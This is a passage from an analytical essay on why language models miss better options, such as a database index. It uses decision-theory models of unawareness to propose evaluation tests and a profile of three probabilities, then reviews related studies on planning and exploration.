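A buyer who is unaware of the lawsuit and a buyer who is certain it will not happen may sign the same contract. *Revealed Unawareness* (Schipper, 2010) shows how a third contract could tell them apart. The payoffs per share below come from a later version of the paper, *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2012).

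| Contract | Lawsuit | No lawsuit | As seen by a buyer unaware of the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The buyer bears the cost of a lawsuit | $80 | $100 | $100 |
| 2. The seller bears the cost | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 3. The seller bears the cost, but the buyer pays extra if there is no lawsuit | $100 | $80 | $100 |

Only the unaware buyer is indifferent among contracts 1, 2 and 3. A buyer who is certain there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between 1 and 2 but prefers 2 to 3, and a buyer who is certain there will be a lawsuit is indifferent between 2 and 3 but prefers 2 to 1.

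For the general test, let $f_E\,g$ be a contract that pays according to $f$ if $E$ happens and according to $g$ otherwise. The decision maker is unaware of $E$ if and only if

$$f_E\,g \sim h_E\,g \quad \text{and} \quad f_{\neg E}\,g \sim h_{\neg E}\,g \quad \text{for all } f, g, h,$$

where $\sim$ means indifference. Changing the payoff in either case makes no difference to the choice. If the decision maker merely gives $E$ probability zero, the first half holds and the second fails, because an event and its negation cannot both have probability zero.

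The test assumes that reading a contract does not change what the buyer has in mind. But the fine print may mention the lawsuit, so the experiment can remove the unawareness it is meant to measure. If the buyer's choices then contradict earlier ones, the experimenter can tell that the buyer became aware of something, but not what it was. Schipper adds that no experimenter can reliably make a person unaware again. This is easy with a language model, since a new session starts from the original prompt, but any bet on whether an index would help still has to mention the index.

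The probabilities in the database example also differ in kind from the buyer's. The 0.0002 is the chance that the model proposes an index, and the model could still be nearly certain that an index would help. Even if we read output probabilities as beliefs, an unsupported option would be a case of probability zero rather than unawareness, because the probabilities of all the other outputs would sum to one.

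### Options that nobody chooses

Theories of random choice are closer to the language model's situation, because their probabilities describe what an agent does. In the best-known one, which Luce published in 1959, every option $x$ has a utility $u(x)$ above zero, and the chance of choosing it from a menu $A$ is

$$p(x, A) = \frac{u(x)}{\sum_{y \in A} u(y)}.$$

With $u(x) = e^{z_x}$ this is the softmax, and as with the softmax, no option ever has a probability of exactly zero.

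People do ignore some options completely, however. Echenique and Saito (2017), in *General Luce Model*, imagine Alice, who never chooses soda when she could have wine but sometimes chooses soda over beer. Luce's rule cannot describe her. A positive utility for soda would make her choose it over wine now and then, and a utility of zero would stop her from ever choosing it over beer. Their extension adds a set $c(A)$ of the options that have any chance on a given menu:

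$$p(x, A) = \begin{cases} u(x) \big/ \sum_{y \in c(A)} u(y) & \text{if } x \in c(A), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A decoder with a cut-off does the same to tokens. In one version of the model, an option stays in $c(A)$ only if no other option on the menu has more than $1 + \alpha$ times its utility. If wine has a utility of 4, beer 2 and soda 1, and $\alpha = 1$, Alice chooses beer over wine a third of the time and soda over beer a third of the time, but never soda over wine.

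If a decoder applied this rule to the four database repairs with $\alpha = 999$, the index would be unsupported, because a larger server is 3,000 times as likely. If the employee then ruled out a larger server and caching, the only other option would be the rewritten query. It is 499 times as likely as the index, so the index would be supported again, with a probability of 0.2 percent.

This calculation assumes that the odds between the last two repairs stay the same when the others are removed, as Luce's rule requires. The odds shifted in Rajput and colleagues' tests, so real models don't always follow this rule.

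Echenique and Saito mostly explain a zero choice probability by dominance, meaning that a much better option was available. They also suggest that the agent may pay no attention to the options outside $c(A)$. Both explanations fit the same choices. Alice knows that soda exists, but someone who had never noticed it on the menu would also order wine every time.

### Actions still to be discovered

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies an agent that does not know all of its possible actions. The paper starts with a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards. It then hides some of the actions from the agent and adds another, *explore*, which may reveal a hidden action. Let $D(j, t)$ be the chance that the $t$-th attempt to explore succeeds after $t - 1$ failures, when $j$ actions are still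 hidden.

If a hidden action would improve the agent's reward, what the agent can learn depends on the sum

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} D(1, t).$$

The agent can learn to act almost optimally if the sum is infinite, but no method can guarantee this if the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed.

In their example, one action is hidden and the chance of finding it is $1/(t+1)^2$, which is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third. The probability that the first $t$ attempts all fail is

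$$\prod_{s=1}^{t} \left(1 - \frac{1}{(s+1)^2}\right) = \frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}.$$

The chance that the agent has still not found the action is 75 percent after one attempt and 62.5 percent after three, and it never falls to 50 percent. An agent that explored forever would have at most an even chance of finding the action, even if it knew that exactly one action was missing and how much reward that action would bring.

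A constant chance of discovery is much better. The sum then grows steadily, and the time needed to learn grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. Halpern and colleagues have the agent explore each state until the sum reaches $\ln(4N/\delta)$, where $N$ is the number of states and $\delta$ the accepted risk of failure. With one state, a risk of 5 percent and a constant chance of 0.0002, this takes about 22,000 attempts. (The procedure divides the risk among several steps, so the chance of missing the action in this one is only 1.25 percent.)

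If an employee draws independent answers under full sampling, each answer has the same chance of suggesting the index. If the decoder excludes the index, that chance is zero. When the employee instead asks for "another idea" within one conversation, the chance can rise or fall. It rises if the model works through the possible repairs without repeating itself, and falls if the model keeps returning to the same few. If the chance falls fast enough, the index may never come up, even though each answer had some chance of including it.

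Exploring makes sense only if one suspects there is something to find. KU-introspection is compatible with this suspicion, because it only rules out knowing *which* event one is unaware of. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) represent the suspicion by adding "none of the above" to the list of known outcomes. A new drug might succeed, fail or have an effect nobody has imagined, and the decision maker can assign a probability and a utility to that unimagined effect. Their theory covers unimagined results of known actions, such as an unforeseen side effect of caching. They leave anticipating new actions, such as a repair the employee has never heard of, to future work.

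### Which sense deserves the word

The term "unaware" fits least well when a model ranks the better option low. *Now that you mention it* (Franke and de Jager, 2008) describes an everyday kind of unawareness that comes from inattention. A woman who has lost her keys checks her pockets and a few other places, then gives up. When someone asks whether she left them in the car, she goes to look. She learned nothing about where the keys were, but hearing the car mentioned was enough to make her check it. Similarly, a model that has just read a list including the index is no longer unaware of the index. If the model ranks the index last, it has misjudged the index or used a different criterion.

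A rarely sampled option is more like the car. If a model recommends a larger server but ranks the index first once the index is listed, the mention has had the same effect as the question about the keys. But a mention can also convey information. In another of Franke and de Jager's examples, a farmer has no eggs for a cake, and a friend who is an expert baker asks whether he has thought of shortbread. The farmer infers that shortbread needs no eggs, since otherwise the friend would not have mentioned it. Similarly, a model may favour an index because someone thought it worth listing. Adding an equally specific but useless repair to the list would help check for this.

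*A Computational Theory of Awareness and Decision Making* (Devanur and Fortnow, 2009) treats this kind of unawareness as a matter of degree. It defines an agent's unawareness of an object as the time the agent needs to generate it, given a context and whatever sources the agent can consult. If the agent never generates the object, its unawareness is infinite. If we count answers instead of time, the model's unawareness of the index averages 5,000 answers under full sampling and is infinite under top-p 0.95. Its unawareness can be far lower in a different context, such as after a question about how databases find rows.

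An unsupported option resembles one of Halpern and colleagues' hidden actions, or a move missing from a player's view of a game. Economists model such a player with a smaller game tree that omits moves the player has not thought of. But the gap may be in the system rather than the model, as with the customer-support agent that has no tool for issuing credits. The missing tool does not by itself make the model unaware of credits, just as a doctor can know about a drug that the local pharmacy does not stock.

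There is a good case against using "unaware" for any of the three. In Schipper's theory, anyone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of its negation, but output probabilities don't have this symmetry. A model could recommend an index in two answers out of ten thousand and write "you do not need an index" in half of the others. Such a model clearly has the concept of an index, in whatever sense a language model has concepts. Most chat models can also explain what an index is when asked. The word "unaware" also suggests a mind that could have been aware, which is a much larger claim than is needed to describe a missing suggestion.

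A model under full sampling gives every string a positive probability, but this does not rule out calling it unaware of something. Halpern and colleagues point out that a mathematician looking for a proof is, in principle, searching through English texts. She could write down any of them, but may still be unaware of the proof technique she needs.

Defenders of the word "unaware" can reply that a behavioural definition is enough for testing. Schipper's test uses only choices, and Devanur and Fortnow's definition uses only the time it takes to produce something. An evaluator can likewise measure how often a model proposes the index and where it ranks the index, without deciding whether the model conceives of anything.

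This reply is convincing for measurement, as long as the evaluator also observes what the model does when it sees the option. Otherwise, the evaluator cannot tell from counts of unprompted answers whether the model neglects an option or would reject it. Schipper's test also assumes consistent preferences. A model that always picks the first contract on the page would look indifferent among all three, and therefore unaware of the lawsuit, even if it could write about lawsuits in detail.

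If we use "unaware" here at all, it best describes an index that the model almost never proposes but ranks first once someone lists it. If the system cannot output the index, or the model ranks it low, it is clearer to say that.

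## Telling the three apart for a particular missed option

The answer "buy a larger server" does not show why the model did not suggest the index. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about models that explain events: a wrong explanation may mean that the model never came up with the right one, or that it considered the right one and chose another. An evaluator who already knows the better option can usually find the cause with four tests. Before starting, the evaluator should write down the criterion, the exact prompt and what counts as an instance of the option. Each trial needs a new session, because mentioning the index changes the conditions under which the model missed it.

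### The four tests

1. *Check whether the system can output the option.* The evaluator reads the tool list, the output format and the length limit. With access to token probabilities, the evaluator also checks whether the decoder keeps at least one wording of the option. A single sampled answer that contains the index settles the question too. If the provider hides its decoder and the index never appears, the entry should be "unknown".
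2. *Estimate the option's probability.* The evaluator sends the original prompt many times and counts. Scoring known wordings, where possible, adds a lower bound. If the most common wording has a probability of 0.00001 and no index turns up in 1,000 answers, the index's probability probably lies between 0.00001 and 0.003.
3. *Show the option among decoys.* The evaluator lists the index with equally plausible repairs, shuffles the list for each trial, asks the model to rank the repairs by the stated criterion, and records where the index comes.
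4. *Give a small hint that does not name the option.* The evaluator repeats the second test with the hint added and compares the two probabilities.

The third test depends on well-chosen decoys. The list should include the three repairs that the model proposes by itself, plus one that it rarely proposes and that would not help, such as an index on the column of customer names. A model that ranks this last decoy as high as the real repair may favour anything called an index. One writer should phrase all the entries in the same style and at the same length, because the models that Choi and colleagues tested chose GPT-5's suggestions far more often than people's. Forty shuffled lists give a rough estimate of how often the model prefers the real repair. If it comes first in 36 of them, its share is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 77 to 96 percent.

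The fourth test can use the same hint as the training example, "Consider how the database finds this month's rows". If the hint raises the index's probability from 0.0002 to 0.1, at least one of 50 sampled answers will almost certainly include the index. The evaluator should also try an irrelevant sentence of the same length and a hint towards a different repair.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used controls of this kind on questions about which situations a series of actions can produce. Giving Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, a complete list of the reachable situations raised its accuracy from 56.9 to 70.0 percent. Irrelevant text made no difference, and a misleading list lowered accuracy by 22.8 percentage points. A correct but incomplete list also lowered accuracy. So if a hint fails, the hint itself may have misled the model, and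 a different one might work.

If each answer costs 2 cents, the 1,000 answers for the second test cost $20, and the other tests cost a few dollars.

### A profile of three values

Three numbers summarise the results: $r$ is 1 if the system can output the option and 0 if it cannot, $p$ is the probability that one answer contains the option, and $q$ is the probability that the model picks the option once it has appeared. The evaluator can also record the probability that an answer contains the option when the model is given the hint, as a sign of how easily $p$ would rise. The index could have any of these profiles.

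| Situation | $r$ | $p$ | $q$ | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.95 removes the index, but the model judges it well | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | Unsupported |
| Full sampling, good judgement | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.9 | Rarely sampled |
| Full sampling, poor judgement | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.1 | Rarely sampled and low-ranked |
| The model often mentions the index but seldom picks it | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Low-ranked |
| The output format has no value for the index, and judgement is poor | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Unsupported and low-ranked |

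Giving a missed option a single label would hide cases where more than one applies. In the last row, the model would still recommend something else even if an engineer added the missing value to the format.

Calderon and colleagues sort facts into similar profiles, and they estimate that profiling a leading model on all 2,150 of their facts costs about $500.

### The chance of a correct final choice

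When a system draws $n$ answers and a model then chooses among them, the chance of success is the chance that the index is in the pool times the chance that the model picks it from there. In terms of the three values, this is

$$P(\text{final choice}) = r \times \big[1-(1-p)^n\big] \times q.$$

The evaluator needs to check $r$ separately even after measuring $p$ with the system's own decoder. An option that the decoder cannot produce has $p = 0$, so $r$ would not change the calculation if $p$ were known exactly, but sampling cannot distinguish zero from a very small probability. The check also matters when $p$ comes from an open copy of the model under full sampling and the product uses a stricter decoder, because an option can then have $p > 0$ even though the product cannot produce it.

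With full sampling and 1,000 answers, the index has an 18 percent chance of appearing. Its chance of becoming the final choice is 16 percent if $q$ is 0.9 and 2 percent if $q$ is 0.1. Setting one factor at a time to its maximum gives an idea of where effort would help.

| | $q = 0.9$ | $q = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers, as measured | 16% | 2% |
| 1,000 answers, but the model always picks the index if it appears | 18% | 18% |
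| The index always appears, but the model chooses as before | 90% | 10% |

If $q$ is already 0.9, a better judge would barely help, so the developer should try to make the index appear more often. If $q$ is 0.1, neither change alone raises the chance above 18 percent.

If an employee asks once and takes the answer, no separate choice follows, so the chance is $p$. This number already reflects any weighing of options the model does while it reasons.

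The value of $q$ applies only to lists like the ones the evaluator used. If merging duplicates reduces 1,000 answers to four distinct repairs, a test with four repairs is a fair guide. Larger samples usually contain more distinct options, and $q$ may fall as the list grows. Lin and colleagues found that their models chose less accurately from longer lists, and that step-by-step reasoning and self-criticism did not stop the decline. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports that shopping agents given more search results generally got worse outcomes for consumers.

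Going from 1,000 to 15,000 answers makes the index 5.2 times as likely to be in the pool, so the overall chance rises unless $q$ drops from 0.9 to below about 0.17. Doubling the sample to 30,000 raises the index's chance of appearing only from 95.0 to 99.8 percent, and a drop in $q$ from 0.9 to 0.85 would more than cancel that gain.

### Published tests on plans and actions

Huang and colleagues come closest to testing production and recognition of plans together. They gave open models several kinds of planning question in free-form, yes/no and multiple-choice versions. The table shows average accuracy on the free-form and yes/no versions. The last column corrects for guessing by doubling the yes/no accuracy and subtracting one, which assumes that "yes" was the correct answer to half of the questions.

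| Question | Free-form | Yes/no | Yes/no, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this plan reach the goal? | 45.5% | 71.3% | 43% |
| What changes after this action? | 46.0% | 85.3% | 71% |
| Which facts can become true? | 29.1% | 75.2% | 50% |
| Which facts must become true on the way to the goal? | 24.5% | 76.8% | 54% |
| Which actions are possible now? | 15.5% | 81.7% | 63% |
| Which actions can ever become possible? | 2.9% | 62.5% | 25% |

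The gap disappears for checking a plan, which is a recognition task in either format, but remains large for the other questions. Part of it comes from the scoring, since a free-form answer could fail by listing only some of the possible actions, while a yes/no question covers one thing at a time. In another part of the study, Qwen3.5 models were right only half the time when judging whether candidate answers were valid, so the recognition figure also depends on how the models are asked.

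Their statistical analysis gives some support to multiplying. Two planning abilities explained the results best, and a model that multiplies the chances of success on each fitted better than one that lets strength in one make up for weakness in the other. In the multiplying model, chances of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09. However, the two abilities were reasoning about single actions and working out everything a series of actions could lead to. Neither corresponds to $p$ or $q$, so the formula for the index still rests on its derivation.

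Salimi and colleagues compared how well models recognize good explanations with how well they write them. On two sets of everyday cause-and-effect problems, models picked the right explanation from a list an average of 84.5 and 82.8 percent of the time, but wrote an acceptable one only 38.2 and 47.5 percent of the time. If each list had two entries, correcting for guessing would lower the recognition scores to 69 and 66 percent, so guessing would explain some of the difference but not most of it. A judge compared each written explanation with a single reference, so it probably marked some good explanations wrong.

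For actions, Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, divide an agent's shortfall into two parts that add up. Their agents had 60 noisy measurements with which to find the best of 160,000 simulated proteins. If $V^*$ is the value of the best protein, $V_{\text{tested}}$ that of the best one the agent measured, and $V_{\text{pick}}$ that of its final choice, then

$$V^* - V_{\text{pick}} = (V^* - V_{\text{tested}}) + (V_{\text{tested}} - V_{\text{pick}}).$$

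The first bracket is the *exploration loss*, which comes from never measuring good candidates, and the second is the *selection loss*, which comes from choosing wrongly among the measured ones. On an artificial landscape where the best candidate was worth 8.76, Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 lost 0.94 to 1.04 through exploration and almost nothing through selection. They used at least three quarters of their measurements on candidates they had already ordered. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as a simple scripted strategy but lost 0.38 through selection, compared with the script's 0.23, because it often relied on a single reading that was high by chance.

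The two failures responded to different remedies. Karim and Keon gave the agents a menu of ten promising candidates they had not yet tried. On data from a real protein, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 measured only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per campaign without the menu, and the value of their final picks rose by more than three units with it. The menu did not detectably change Gemini 3.1 Pro's picks. When Karim and Keon replayed that model's campaigns on the artificial landscape with a last round of repeat measurements, they recovered about a quarter of the selection loss. On the same landscape, the menu led the other three models to better candidates but made them worse at choosing among those they had measured, so the equivalent of $q$ again fell as the pool improved.

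In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use an option they come across. They planted complete solutions in the agents' working environments and counted how often the agents saw them and how often they used them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents saw the planted file in 79 to 81 percent of runs and used it in 37 to 50 percent. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, the open model gpt-oss-120b was shown in 97.5 percent of runs a notice that a certain command returns the complete solution, but it called the command in only 0.5 percent of runs.

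Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of curiosity, though an agent might also avoid such a command because using it looks like cheating. Either way, a ranking test can overstate $q$ for an agent. The test forces the model to compare the index with the alternatives, whereas an agent that comes across the index in a manual can read on and do something else.

None of these studies measures all three values for a single option that a model missed. They report averages over many problems, and the option a model fails to produce in one test is often not the one it recognises in another.

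### Remedies for each sense

In the table below, "shown" means at least one experiment found the effect, mostly on tasks involving facts, mathematics or programming. "Inferred" means the entry follows from the definitions or from a calculation.

| Remedy | Unsupported option | Rarely sampled option | Low-ranked option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the decoder or action list | Works if it removes the obstacle (inferred) | A higher temperature helps but spoils long answers (inferred) | Agents with fewer tools more often used a solution they had seen (shown) |
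| More samples | No effect (inferred) | Works with a large enough budget (shown) | No effect, and longer lists can make choices worse (shown) |
| Varied prompts | Can get past a cut-off but not a mask or missing tool (inferred) | Often works (shown) | Can help if the criterion was unclear (inferred) |
| Longer reasoning | No effect on a mask or missing tool (inferred) | Recovers many stored facts (shown) | Helps on some tasks (shown) |
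| Hints in training | Can lift a token above a cut-off (inferred) | Modest gains in mathematics (shown) | Unknown |
| Better verifiers | No effect (inferred) | No effect on $p$ (inferred) | Works when answers are easy to check (shown) |
| Naming the option | Can get past a cut-off but not a mask or missing tool (inferred) | Works if the model judges the option well (shown) | No effect, since the model has already seen it (inferred) |

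The entries on tools and reasoning for low-ranked options come from Engländer and colleagues, who studied whether agents use solutions they have seen. Ignoring a solution is not exactly ranking it low, but the outcome is the same. On programming tasks, agents given a file editor as well as a command line were more successful overall but less likely to use a solution they had seen. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18 percent of the solutions it had seen at low reasoning effort and 46 percent at high effort. On AppWorld, the share stayed near zero at every level of effort.

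Naming the option is the easiest remedy when the model rarely samples it. Gekhman and colleagues got a larger gain from adding missing correct answers to a list of 1,000 samples than from choosing better among the samples. An evaluator can name the index for this employee, but can't name the missing option for every future user with a different problem. A general question, such as how the database finds its rows, may help more of them, and the fourth test measures whether it does.

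If the profile has more than one bad value, the developer should fix a zero first, because no other remedy can affect the final choice until $r$ is 1. After that, the table of maximum gains is a better guide than any fixed order.

### Why approval does not prove earlier awareness

Once the evaluator lists the index, the model has information it lacked when it answered the employee. It may rank the index first because the list helped it retrieve stored information, because it worked out the benefits while ranking, or because it treats a listed repair as a recommendation. A high rank is evidence about $q$, but only weak evidence that the model considered the index when it recommended a larger server.

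Merely naming an answer can sway a model a good deal. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one in the reasoning of four Qwen3 models. The models gave the inserted answer in 27.5 to 41.8 percent of these cases, although they still had the full evidence.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, found that further reasoning can undo the effect. They interrupted a small model at 90 points where it had a correct answer to a mathematics problem, and inserted a sentence claiming that a wrong answer was correct. The model was right 32.2 percent of the time when it had to answer at once, and 93.6 percent of the time when it could continue reasoning, which is almost as often as without the insertion. An evaluator should therefore let the model reason before asking it to rank the repairs. A repair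 may be harder to check than a mathematics answer, though, so the model could recover less often.

Asking the model to explain its approval does not solve the problem. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes models that were given a wrong answer and had to produce reasoning for it. One model correctly arrived at 18, then changed the calculation without justification to reach the required 36. A model that fluently explains why an index is best may likewise have started from the list and constructed an argument to fit it.

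### Options considered and then dropped

A model may compare the index with a larger server in its reasoning and then leave the index out of its answer. The second test would then record a tiny $p$, and the evaluator might conclude that the index hardly ever comes up. If 30 percent of the reasoning texts mention the index but only 0.02 percent of the answers recommend it, the model needs better judgement or a clearer criterion, and a hint about how databases find rows would help little.

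If the reasoning is visible, the evaluator can compare how often the option appears in the reasoning with how often it appears in final answers. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) gives GPT-5 a rubric for a similar task, with a separate category for reasoning that reaches the correct answer but does not commit to it. Written reasoning is not a full record of what the model computes, so the index may have played a part even if the reasoning never mentions it.

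Zhou and colleagues used a more direct method. Every 512 tokens, they copied the unfinished reasoning, ended the copy there and asked for an answer, while the original continued undisturbed. In 3.4 percent of 2,936 attempts, the small model had a correct answer by the 2,048th token but finished with a wrong one.

The average is a poor guide to any one missed option, because ten of the 367 problems produced 40 percent of these losses. On five problems, the model lost a correct answer in at least five of eight attempts. An evaluator who wants to know whether the index was dropped has to run the test on the employee's own prompt. To do that, the evaluator must be able to interrupt the model's reasoning, which the leading commercial models generally do not allow.

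### Unknown options and rare first steps

The procedure starts with a better option that the evaluator already knows, so it cannot find one that nobody has thought of. Karim and Keon could calculate the exact exploration loss because they had a value for each of their 160,000 candidates. No such list exists for database repairs or company strategies. An evaluator can collect candidates from specialists, manuals and several different models, but will still miss any option that none of them include. Because the procedure starts with options the model missed, a collection of profiles does not show how often the model misses good options in general.

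Plans with several steps are harder to classify, because one unlikely step can make the whole plan unlikely. Suppose a repair takes five steps, and the model takes the first with probability 0.001 and each later one with probability 0.9. The whole plan has a probability of about 0.0007, which suggests that the model would hardly ever think of it. But when given the first step, the model completes the plan about 66 percent of the time.

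Some evidence suggests that models stay with an early choice. *Failing to Explore* (2026) had language models search for the highest point of a hidden landscape. They often settled on a nearby peak early and spent most of their remaining attempts around it. In one of Salimi and colleagues' tests, models had to name the group behind a cyberattack while evidence arrived over four to six turns. They named the same group at every turn in 78.5 percent of 400 cases, and only seven cases went from a wrong first answer to a right final one. Neither result proves that a rare first step kept the models from finding a plan they could otherwise have completed.

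An evaluator can test which step of the known plan the model seldom takes. They carry out the first step, let the model continue, and measure how often it finishes, then repeat this from each later step. Once they have found the step, they can give a hint about it alone.
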